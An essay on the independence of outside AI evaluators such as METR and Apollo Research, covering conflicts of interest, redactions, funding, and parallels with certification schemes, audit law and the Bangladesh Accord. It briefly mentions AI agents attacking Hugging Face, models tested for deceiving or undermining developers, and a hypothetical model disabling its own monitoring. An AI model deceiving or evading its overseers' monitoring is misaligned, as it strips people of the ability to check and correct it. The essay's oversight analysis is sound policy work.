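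Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to reduce conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in the relevant report. One member of the November assessment team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, according to Bot Mutiny. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work. Moving the researcher to another project would have been safer, but with fewer than 30 technical staff METR may not have had a replacement.

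Disclosure helps careful readers most. A reader who knows about the job offer can be more suspicious of the report, but can't tell which sentences, if any, would have been different without it. Donors, tokens and job offers are also fairly easy to list, but a researcher who has come to see the industry's difficulties as the industry does has nothing specific to declare.

METR's broader strategy is to accept imperfect terms and improve them with each project. There is some evidence that this works. In October 2025, a non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication. By the time of the pilot, companies could approve only the use of their own private information. In November 2026, Anthropic could still redact material, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether the redactions affected METR's findings. The summary for Claude Mythos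 5.2 shows that progress was uneven.

A group that had insisted on the November terms in 2025 might have got nothing, or Anthropic might have agreed because it wanted a credible reviewer. As far as its list of updates shows, METR has never publicly refused a project over the terms, so there is no way to know how much it could have demanded.

### Critics who never advised the companies

Outsiders tended to criticize earlier and more bluntly on public matters. In 2025, SaferAI, which had advised G42 but not Anthropic, worked only from published frameworks and marked down every company for not promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A year later, the lack of that promise allowed Anthropic to remove most of METR's best evidence. Williams and Freund, and Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, also criticized version 3.0 directly.

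Outsiders also made stronger demands. After the November assessment, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing it but supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence. METR had asked only for clearer standards on what companies should disclose. A group that hopes to return to Anthropic's offices would find it awkward to call for a subpoena, though METR may also think a subpoena would make other companies less willing to let evaluators in.

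Mowshowitz was not surprised that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and thought METR should not have been either. Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more. The outsiders who took the company at its word were closer to the truth here than some of the specialists. But Anthropic was claiming the larger number, so METR's caution doesn't look like loyalty to the company, and METR revised its view after seeing the data.

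METR found things that no outsider could have learned from the public reports, including the pressure on the chain of thought and the different wording of the private August report. Its claims were also narrower and easier to act on. Anthropic can quickly correct a miscounted survey answer, but it can do little about the charge that it chose the wrong evaluator except choose another.

The outsiders also depended on METR more than their tone suggests. Gyges's strongest points about social ties and free tokens come from METR's own disclosures, and Mowshowitz and Brinsa were both writing about METR's findings. This dependence weakens the protection a separate critic should provide. In the earlier illustration, an adviser and an outsider together missed few bad policies because each reviewed them independently. If the outsider learns about a company's private conduct only through the adviser,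 a redaction in the adviser's report also keeps that information from the outsider.

Openness also exposes a company to more criticism. METR's list of updates includes detailed reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which let METR see private material, but none of xAI. If a company does not give METR access, METR cannot report its survey answers. The company still faces critics such as SaferAI, who can mark down a vague policy but cannot learn what happened inside the company.

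## Does an outside group's involvement make a company's policy legitimate?

A company may deserve to decide how much risk to take, but the involvement of independent experts doesn't settle whether it does. Few people will read the company's safety framework or METR's reviews of its risk reports, while many more will hear that experts took part, and some of them will conclude that the company deserves to make that decision.

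When Anthropic decides that a model's benefits justify its risks, most of the people who would bear the risks have no part in the decision. Governments have also begun to build laws around these frameworks. A company that says it needs nobody's permission because its policy binds only itself therefore has a weaker argument than it would for a policy on office hours.

### Acceptance and justification

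In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) say an institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, and sociological legitimacy if it is widely believed to have that right. They were writing about bodies that states create, such as the World Trade Organization, so their ideas need some adapting to apply to a company.

Cashore's work on certification mostly explains why people believe a scheme is legitimate. A forest certification scheme can't fine or jail a logger, so it has to persuade companies, buyers and campaigners to accept its rules. Cashore distinguishes pragmatic, moral and cognitive acceptance. A sawmill's acceptance is pragmatic if it joins because a big retailer buys only labelled wood. This kind of acceptance is fragile, because the sawmill may leave when the retailer stops asking for the label. Acceptance is moral if people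 think the scheme is right, and cognitive if they take it for granted. An NGO's name probably helps most with moral acceptance.

Acceptance of this kind may not amount to authority. Bernstein's *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (2011) argues that a body has no real authority if its members decide each time whether to go along with it. They have to accept some decisions they would not have made themselves. By this test, Anthropic's policy had limited authority even over Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to pause when it changed its mind about pausing alone.

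### What could justify a private rule-maker?

A rule-maker can base its claim to legitimacy on who takes part, how it makes decisions and what results. Suppose three engineers run a town's water supply and keep the water clean, but they meet in private and answer to nobody. Residents have good reason to drink the water, but they would have no way to object if the engineers cut off one street to save money.

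Scholars disagree about whether good results can make up for narrow participation. Some think an effective scheme needs less participation, according to the research review in *Differences in effectiveness of forest certification between the global North and South* (van Ravenhorst, 2019). Others think participation and good results support each other, because people who helped make a rule are more likely to back it.

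Participation is also hard to define. Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, argues in the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* that there is no agreed way to choose "stakeholders". A woman working in a Moroccan mine could represent workers, women, Africa or developing countries, and each scheme decides which of these she represents. She could also take part through an advisory panel or a comment form without gaining any power.

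Buchanan and Keohane judge a global institution's legitimacy by whether it respects basic human rights, delivers benefits that a feasible alternative wouldn't, and does roughly what it says it does. They don't expect it to be as democratic as a state. Because people disagree about what such institutions should aim for, they also want outsiders to have enough information to challenge the goals themselves. Being accountable to somebody isn't enough. They note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors. An AI company that answers to its investors has a similar problem.

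### Why newer schemes make fewer democratic claims

The first certification schemes emphasized participation. Dingwerth (2017), in *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*, explains that the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) was a new kind of body that had appointed itself to make rules for others, so it had to justify why anyone should accept them. A large part of its justification was that its three chambers had equal votes. Later schemes copied the model, and in 2004 ISEAL, an umbrella body for certification schemes, adopted a code for setting standards. The 2014 version requires at least 60 days of public comment on a new or revised standard, and voting rules that stop any one type of stakeholder from controlling the decision.

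Newer schemes for palm oil, cotton and sugar cane say less about votes and more about growth and performance. Dingwerth says this is because private rule-making had become familiar, so newcomers had less to explain, and because it had spread to subjects on which governments had already agreed goals. For example, two private organisations wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for counting companies' emissions. Governments had already adopted the goal of cutting emissions in the Kyoto Protocol, so the organisations didn't have to justify it and mainly had to show that they knew how to count emissions.

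Much of the evidence on newer schemes comes from their own websites and reports, which are better evidence of a change in the schemes' arguments than in their procedures. One exception to this change is the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), an early scheme that still reports on its inclusiveness in more detail than many later ones do.

On this account, we would expect AI companies to have made strong democratic claims in 2023, when few governments had rules on severe AI risks. Anthropic instead emphasised the expertise of the people who had advised it. Dingwerth's argument suggests this is because private rule-makers rely less on democratic claims when people see a subject as technical. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, for example, justifies its work almost entirely by technical expertise. But nuclear operators also answer to strong state regulators, and AI companies had no comparable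 regulators in 2023.

### Who governs forty schemes

In a multi-stakeholder initiative, companies share governance with civil society groups and sometimes governments. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 initiatives that set international standards, including the FSC, the MSC, the palm oil roundtable and the Global Network Initiative. MSI Integrity is a human rights nonprofit that began as a project at Harvard Law School. Over ten years, its staff interviewed hundreds of people and analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures, according to MSI Integrity's *Background*. They also invited each initiative to check the data about it.

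| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Do companies and civil society groups both sit on the main governing body? | Yes, in 98% of schemes that disclose its members |
| Do people affected by the industry sit on it? | In 13%, and they have a majority in none |
| Can people bring a complaint to the scheme? | Not in almost a third of schemes |
| Do schemes that take complaints publish specific outcomes? | 7 of 27 do |
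| Have schemes directly measured their effect on affected people in the past five years? | 5 of the 20 oldest have |

MSI Integrity doesn't think NGOs can simply represent the people affected. NGOs usually have less money and time than companies, and they need corporate support to pass major reforms. An NGO in a distant capital may also know little about what a plantation worker is afraid to tell an auditor.

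MSI Integrity concludes that these schemes can be useful for learning and building trust but have failed to protect people's rights or hold companies accountable, and that they should not replace regulation. It wants governments to treat a scheme's existence as a sign of a gap in the law.

The review provides better evidence about how schemes are designed than about their effects. Public documents can show that farm workers have no seat on a board, but they are much weaker evidence about how the workers are treated. MSI Integrity argues that schemes offering assurances to the public should publish enough evidence to support them. That is a sensible rule for a government deciding whether to rely on a scheme. But the report also makes the stronger claim that schemes have failed, and a lack of evidence that they work doesn't prove this.

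### The schemes' reply

ISEAL's *Response to MSI Integrity report* agrees that certification can't replace regulation but maintains that certification can contribute to it. ISEAL thinks the report should have said more about the differences between schemes. That complaint is fair, since the 40 schemes range from labels with outside audits to bodies that mainly ask members to report. The response also cites a library of more than 700 studies on certification and similar tools, but the number of studies doesn't show what they found. Most of the research has been on farming and forestry, and MSI Integrity describes that research as mixed and inconclusive.

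ISEAL's most relevant warning for AI is that companies increasingly write their own voluntary standards, with less oversight and less outside involvement. A frontier safety framework is such a standard. If schemes that give NGOs half the seats are too weak to rely on, a policy that a company writes with one or two advisers has even less claim to legitimacy.

Bennett Freeman, who helped to start or run four of the schemes, replied in the Harvard clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* series that their founders meant to supplement governments "and not supplant" them. He conceded that the founders had involved too few people from poorer countries and that the Fair Labor Association suffered from having no trade unions on its board. Whatever the founders intended, a government can still use a scheme as an excuse for inaction.

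### Do NGO names give cover and delay law?

There is good evidence that schemes can give a misleading impression. More than three-quarters of the 40 schemes use a word such as "sustainable", "fair" or "responsible" in their name or mission. MSI Integrity examined eight prominent supply-chain schemes and found that only one required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date. Freeman describes a similar problem at the Global Network Initiative. Its principles cover how companies respond to government demands but not what companies do with their customers' data, yet people think it protects free expression and privacy online in general.

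It is much harder to show that voluntary schemes delayed laws. A researcher would need to find a law that a government was ready to pass but shelved because a scheme existed. MSI Integrity's summary report names no such law. Its evidence is more indirect. It reports that people often saw the schemes as a compromise between binding law and no regulation, and that at least 16 of 23 national plans on business and human rights mention them. Freeman led the work on one scheme, on security at mines and oil fields, while serving as a US State Department official. So governments put real effort into voluntary schemes, but they might not have passed laws without them.

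In forestry, the order of events suggests that certification did not simply displace government regulation. Talks on a binding convention failed in 1992, before the FSC existed, partly because countries with large forests regarded their forests as a matter of national sovereignty. The FSC may still have reduced the pressure on governments to try again. But it probably could not have replaced them, since research that van Ravenhorst cites suggests that certification works better in countries that enforce their forestry laws.

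Private rules have more clearly supported public ones. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol gave companies a way to count emissions after governments had set the goal. The EU's Renewable Energy Directive recognises voluntary schemes, so a private body's checks can carry legal weight. This gives schemes a new opportunity to borrow credibility from other organisations. Fern, a forest campaign group, reported that some of these schemes cited membership of ISEAL, or compliance with its code, as a sign of reliable auditing. ISEAL's *Correction to Fern publication on voluntary schemes recognised by EU RED* disputed this description and distinguished ISEAL's ordinary members from those that commit to following the code.

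Certification schemes may also lobby for stricter laws. In *Ensuring reliable sustainability claims for EU consumers*, an open letter to the European Commission, ISEAL supported tougher rules on environmental claims and asked that the law allow claims about whole products as well as their components. The letter is evidence that schemes don't always resist regulation, though it is poor evidence of selflessness, because stricter rules would presumably help ISEAL's members by removing weaker labels from the market.

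So far, AI companies' safety frameworks seem to have prepared the way for regulation more than displaced it, since California, New York and the EU have all based rules on them. But the frameworks also gave lawmakers a ready-made model for letting each company choose its own thresholds.

### Whom does a small technical nonprofit represent?

Americans seem to like the idea of expert oversight. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites a survey in which 56% would entrust guardrails for AI to "independent subject matter experts", and another in which 86% favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if these slowed development. But people who trust independent experts in general might not trust an evaluator that depends on the company for access, or a policy that the company can rewrite.

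Nobody elected METR to speak for the public. Anthropic credited no trade union or community group, and no government from Africa, Asia or Latin America, as an outside source for its 2023 policy, though it may have consulted others without naming them. Companies based outside the US and UK, such as G42 and Naver, have also written frameworks, but G42 doesn't represent the people of Abu Dhabi, where it is based. The governments that met in Seoul in 2024 left each company to choose its own thresholds.

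A nonprofit can protect people who never asked it to. Almost everyone wants to avoid an engineered pandemic, so a tester doesn't need a public vote in every country before checking whether models could help cause one. Representation matters more when safeguards have downsides. Suppose a company blocks advanced questions about viruses but makes an exception for approved laboratories, most of them in rich countries. A disease researcher elsewhere might lose a useful tool, and that researcher's government, if consulted, might have asked for a different exception.

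Anthropic's policy has a mixed record on procedure. It has no equivalent of the public comment period in ISEAL's code, and everyone who approves amendments belongs to the company's own governance. But Anthropic publishes its changes with reasons, and it must explain in its risk reports why it is going ahead. Buchanan and Keohane regard such public justification as an important part of legitimacy. The redactions in autumn 2026 weakened that justification because outsiders could not examine the evidence that METR had found most informative.

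It has also become harder to argue that a voluntary policy is legitimate because of its results. In 2023, the main alternative was no rules on severe AI risks, so even a weak policy could be an improvement. Now that some governments have passed laws, a voluntary policy has to do more than repeat the company's legal duties. Anthropic's external reviews probably do, at least in California, where the law leaves developers to describe their own approach.

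### What expertise can justify

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives one of the better arguments for deferring to experts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Raz, an authority is normally justified if people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. A hiker who wants to avoid avalanches does better to follow the forecaster than to inspect the snow alone, even if the hiker had no say in choosing the forecaster. Similarly, a government that wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen does better to rely on a competent tester than to judge for itself. Consent can't replace the tester's competence, because a faulty test would still miss dangerous models even if everyone approved it.

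METR can help estimate the risk from a model, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk strangers should bear so that other people can use the model. Anthropic makes that judgment itself under version 3.0 of its safety policy. An expert adviser may improve the risk estimate, but that doesn't give the company any more right to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Deferring to experts also makes sense only if they judge better than the people deferring to them. Some outsiders who simply believed Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up its research came closer to the truth than some specialists did. This is only one question, and METR found problems that no outsider could have seen. Still, people who can't check the evidence partly have to trust that the experts are reliable.

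### Does expert evaluation narrow the agenda?

Kalkar and colleagues think the present arrangement affects which questions evaluators ask. AI companies largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing and what the public learns. The companies are mainly concerned with the abilities of their newest models and the risk of catastrophe, so evaluators build their methods and careers around these subjects and give less attention to everyday harms that are already happening. Even a formally independent evaluator can therefore spend all its time on the developer's questions.

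Their best example is a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model would kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A hiring system that wrongly rejected 100,000 applicants would not qualify, however careful the evaluators were, although discrimination law might cover it.

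The evaluators' backgrounds could add to the problem. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found evaluators and company staff often belong to the same social circles and hold similar views about AI risk. If so, adding a second or third technical nonprofit might not bring in new concerns. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include people who know the places where companies and public bodies use AI, such as disability advocates when a team tests whether disabled people can use a system.

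One reply is that narrow technical questions need specialist bodies. A panel of patients, workers and teachers couldn't test whether a model can hack into a bank, and a nonprofit that also had to study hiring, schools and energy use might do all of it badly. Catastrophes also deserve special attention because society can't learn from them by trial and error. Courts, labour regulators and other institutions already deal with many everyday harms, but very few groups can test for the rarer ones.

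Kalkar and colleagues accept some of this. They don't want outside evaluation of every AI tool, and they think existing rules are sometimes enough. They would let lawmakers decide which risks need independent checks and let evaluators do the checking. This division answers much of the objection to narrow experts. A specialist in biological weapons can ignore hiring without harming job applicants if a public body has made sure that someone else is examining it.

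The authors have interests of their own, since their affiliations include the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and a wider remit would mean more work for evaluators. They also don't show that METR's attention to catastrophe took money or staff away from research on other harms, which might have received no more support without it. Their evidence is better on how lawmakers define the problem. Of the eight state and federal measures they list, only the three aimed at catastrophic risks require or propose regular audits of frontier developers or their models.

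## Which arrangements protect both influence and independence?

A law can require an AI company to undergo an audit and still let the company choose the auditor, pay for the audit and remove parts of the report. Each power gives the company a different kind of control over its assessor, so no single safeguard deals with all of them. Paying reviewers from a neutral fund also doesn't make them independent when they have to judge a clause they wrote themselves.

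The best evidence supports having someone other than the company choose and pay the assessors. AI companies have barely begun to do that. They have given up more control over publication, though they still decide how much of the evidence the public can see.

### Separating advice from assessment

The obvious remedy for self-review is to stop a group from assessing work it helped to produce. The US Congress applied this remedy to company auditors in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from selling Enron other services than from auditing it. Under the Act, a firm can't audit a listed company while keeping its books, designing its financial systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audits. It can still give tax advice if a committee of the client's board approves in advance.

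It is less clear that the banned services had done much harm. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors of companies in financial trouble were no less willing to warn that a client might not survive when they earned more from other services. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, studied companies that had to correct their accounts and found no significant sign that buying financial systems or internal audits from the auditor made corrections more likely. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor came to know the business better. Companies that bought more of some other, unspecified services had more corrections.

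In *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, however, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work showed more signs of having adjusted their profits to meet expectations, although later researchers disputed their methods.

These findings may not apply to AI. An accounting firm that approves false accounts can face ruinous lawsuits from investors, and it has many other clients who would notice a scandal. A nonprofit that wrongly calls a model safe faces much weaker penalties, so a conflict of interest could affect its judgment more. The studies also measured fees, but reviewing their own work can bias unpaid advisers too.

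The tax result does suggest keeping the ban narrow, since an adviser's knowledge of a company can make it a better assessor. Suppose there are three companies and only three groups with the necessary skills, each advising a different company. Barring groups from assessing their own clients would leave each company with two possible assessors, while barring them from assessing any company in the industry would leave none.

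Anthropic's policy doesn't clearly separate advisers from reviewers. Under version 3.0, the company will usually ask "trusted external parties" to comment on a draft risk report before executives approve it. The policy's conditions for external reviewers don't exclude people who commented on the draft. In 2025, a few METR staff commented informally on a report that METR later reviewed. Anthropic could fix this by adding a sentence that bars anyone who worked on a policy or report from giving the official verdict on it.

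A former adviser should still be free to publish its own criticism, as long as it states its past role at the top. Otherwise the rule would silence some of the people who know the policy's weak points best. Readers can discount an adviser's praise for a clause it helped write and still learn a lot from its complaint that the company ignored that clause.

### Choosing and paying the assessor

Separate bodies don't help much if the company can choose a lenient one. In the Gujarat experiment, assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and re-checking their work without warning together cut false reports by about 80%. Sarbanes-Oxley took a weaker approach, moving the hiring of auditors from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors but leaving the company to pay the fee. It also set up a regulator to inspect the audit firms, funded by a levy on listed companies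 so that no single company can cut off its funding.

Anthropic's reviewer rules resemble the committee model. The company consults its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust but chooses the reviewers itself. Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead and must have incentives to be candid. Neither reviewers nor their managers may be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The rules don't mention friends or former colleagues, who are probably much more common in such a small field.

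The policy doesn't specify who pays, and Anthropic has since used more than one funding arrangement. METR relies on donors, while Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic conceded when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

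Accenture depends much less on AI evaluation than METR does, so it should find the contract easier to give up. But it also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading supplier. Congress worried about similar commercial ties when auditors sold consulting.

Apollo Research charges for testing whether AI models would deceive or undermine their developers. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should get a fair market price until a better system exists. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and staff with a financial interest in a company don't take part in its evaluation. It also turns down other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules stop a company from buying a particular verdict, but the company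 can still hire someone else next year, which gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient even when this year's fee is fixed.

A common pool would let evaluators criticize a company without losing funding. Suppose five companies each pay $20 million a year into a fund, and a public body uses it to hire evaluators. An evaluator that publishes a damning report on one company loses no funding, because the company still owes its $20 million and doesn't decide who receives it. The companies could still weaken the arrangement by controlling the fund's board, so some outsiders would need votes on it.

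Funding is probably an easier problem to solve than access, though. METR is well funded but still can't enter a laboratory uninvited. For AI, a funding pool would do much more good if the body running it also chose the evaluators and the companies had agreed in advance to let them in. Random assignment would rarely make sense with so few candidates. The body could instead pick from a short list and let the company object to an evaluator on stated grounds, such as poor security.

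### The right to publish, and what it leaves out

The right to publish without approval blocks a company's most direct form of control. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's reviewers may publish concerns about a risk report and about how the company behaved during the review. They must also say whether they think the redactions are justified and whether any redacted material matters to their disagreements with the company. Readers can then tell whether a dispute is about evidence that only the company and its reviewers have seen.

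Anthropic offered METR similar terms in October 2026, when it began giving six of the group's staff employee-level access. Anthropic gave up any veto. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the company can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a cut justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

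Even so, a right to publish conclusions doesn't include a right to publish the evidence. Anthropic cut from the November assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A UK House of Commons committee asked about the cuts, and White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied by letter on 4 December. White declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, for the reasons Anthropic had already given. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, accepted that the cuts make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

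The company could show the full report in confidence to a second reader, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or a rival evaluator, and let that reader say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The company could then keep its secrets without asking everyone to trust METR alone. This would also restore some of the protection lost when outside critics know about a company only through one evaluator's reports.

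An easier measure is to include a standard statement about redactions. The report on METR's pilot with four companies states at the start that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement can spare readers much of the guessing about whether redactions matter, though they have to take METR's word for it.

OpenAI kept more control when it signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

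A further condition bars Apollo from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a system for monitoring AI agents was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs, but if the logs no longer exist, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. The rule has a fair purpose, because an engineer may be wrong or passing on gossip, but a company will be least willing to confirm the information that would embarrass it most.

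Apollo is protected by its right to announce when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and to explain how the refusal limits its findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such a right "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as essential to the project. The right should work well if refusals are rare, since each one will attract attention. If Apollo's report lists thirty refusals, readers will learn that OpenAI was uncooperative but not what it withheld.

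### The terms of 2026 side by side

The case for putting evaluators inside companies is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that an evaluator who sees only the model can't check, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company uses a model.

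Two sets of proposals appeared soon after the heads of several AI companies endorsed the idea in September. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) followed twelve days later. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them in public. The table compares both proposals with the arrangements that companies have accepted. Its last row combines Apollo's principles with Apollo's payment rules.

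| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews under Anthropic's version 3.0 | Anthropic, after consulting its board and Trust | Not specified | A nearly complete risk report and some answers to questions | The reviewer, except for confidential information | Anthropic, by changing its policy |
| METR inside Anthropic, October | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and offices | About the same as Anthropic's own risk team | METR, after cuts in categories fixed in advance | Anthropic, according to Gyges |
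| Assessors at OpenAI, November | OpenAI | METR takes no company money; Apollo usually charges a market price | Some internal resources, depending on the assessment | Under Apollo's terms, the assessor, after redactions and with limits on using conversations | Apollo's pilot lasts four months |
| AI Evaluator Forum conditions | The company, which should pick several independent groups | Open, but never tied to findings | Equal to that of senior staff who assess the same risks | The evaluator, after a time-limited redaction process | The company, but not as retaliation |
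| Apollo Research principles and norms | The developer, as a client | The client, at a market price and never tied to results | Equivalent to an employee's | Public reports on the developer's safety claims | Depends on the contract |

The company chooses its assessor in every row, including those for proposals from evaluators. The evaluators could have asked for someone else to choose, but they mostly asked for better treatment once they were working with a company. Some people who signed the Forum's letter lead groups that hope to do this work, so they have an interest in companies starting soon, on terms that companies will accept.

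The Forum's conditions are still stricter than what the companies have offered. They exclude evaluators that have other significant business with the company, which could rule out a large consultancy. Evaluators could contact the company's board directly, and their funding would continue even after an unflattering report. Companies would also let evaluators explain where they disagree with one another, which would help a government decide how far to rely on any one evaluator.

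The two companies' offers differ most on access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements fall short of that promise, though OpenAI presents them as meeting a separate commitment that companies made at the White House. METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run but can't look at others. Choosing the largest run at least makes it hard for OpenAI to steer METR towards one with unusually little misbehaviour.

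Goodfire, by contrast, studies what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. The work may be very useful, but it is closer to advice than to assessment, even though OpenAI's announcement puts all four groups under the same heading.

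GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent problems. Apollo's four-month pilot won't provide continuous scrutiny unless OpenAI extends it. The route for urgent problems matters because a quarterly report would be too slow if an evaluator discovered that a model had been disabling its own monitoring. The evaluator would need to know whom to call, and what to do if that person took no action.

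### A contract that outsiders can enforce

Every arrangement in the table eventually lets the company withdraw. Garment workers' unions found a partial solution in Bangladesh. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building collapsed there, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, dozens of clothing brands had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations.

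The Accord differed from ordinary factory audits in several ways. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Brands funded the Accord according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, but an independent chief inspector ran the inspections and the Accord published the results. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award.

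The unions used this power in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands they accused of failing to get dangerous factories repaired on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay towards repairs at its suppliers. Members of the Forest Stewardship Council had no comparable power, since an unhappy NGO could only vote, complain or leave.

Several labour rights groups helped campaign for the Accord and signed it as witnesses, but had no vote on the steering committee. They later used the published inspection results to criticise brands, including H&M, for slow repairs. The groups had helped bring about the agreement and were still free to attack the companies that signed it, partly because they didn't need the brands' permission to see the evidence.

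The binding terms may not fully explain why factories became safer. A rival programme set up by a group of mostly North American retailers, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, gave unions no share of control, yet it also reported that its factories had completed most of their repairs. Both programmes had large budgets and qualified engineers, and both began after a terrible disaster. Any of these factors could explain much of the improvement.

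The Accord was also narrow, covering fires, wiring and unsafe buildings, which engineers can measure, but not wages. Its contracts could not protect it from pressure by Bangladesh's government and factory owners, and in 2020 it handed its local work to a new council on which the owners also sit.

An AI company and an evaluator could start with a one-year access agreement that the company may end early only for a stated reason, such as a security breach, with an arbitrator to decide disputes. The contract could also require the company to give notice before changing a safety policy that the evaluator is checking. This would stop the company from ending the relationship over a bad report, but it would not give the evaluator a say in whether a model is released.

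Evaluators have much less bargaining power than the unions did in 2013, when customers were watching the brands closely and every brand wanted to be seen acting. The best time for evaluators to ask is probably in the months after a serious AI incident. Anthropic and OpenAI made their offers in the autumn of 2026, after a run of incidents with AI agents. Offers like these are worth getting into contracts before the pressure on the companies fades.

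### Jobs, drafts and departures

The hope of a job can influence even an evaluator whom no company pays. Sarbanes-Oxley deals with this through a cooling-off period. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or chief financial officer, the audit firm generally can't audit that company for the next year. The law also requires the lead partner on an audit to hand over to someone else after five years.

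A similar rule would apply to cases like METR's conflict over a job offer during its November assessment. An evaluator could agree not to join a company for a year after assessing it, and to leave the assessment as soon as serious job talks begin. This would burden individual researchers, since only a handful of employers need their skills, and some would refuse to become evaluators on those terms. Paying them during the waiting period would help. The rule would not address old friendships, which rarely end after a year apart.

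Publishing drafts and advice lets outsiders see whether an adviser changed anything and notice when the adviser later reviews its own proposal. METR's publication on gpt-oss is a small example. But a company might speak less freely if it expected every early draft to appear online. It could instead wait until a few months after the policy takes effect, then publish a list of the changes outsiders proposed and its answer to each, which is most of what readers need to know.

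If an evaluator has the right to leave publicly and give its reasons, the public can learn more from its silence. METR let companies withdraw from its 2026 pilot in secret, so the public could learn nothing from a company's absence. A better contract would require both sides to announce the end of an arrangement within, say, a month, and let the evaluator explain why it ended. The company could still end the evaluator's access, but it would have to answer questions about the decision. FERN's departure from the Forest Stewardship Council suggests that leaving publicly has limited effect, since the council carried on. An AI evaluator's departure would attract more attention, because there are so few AI evaluators.

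### Compulsory assessment and licensed assessors

Legislators can require some of what evaluators now have to negotiate. A law can oblige companies to undergo an outside assessment, or it can only set up a system for approving assessors and let companies decide whether to use one.

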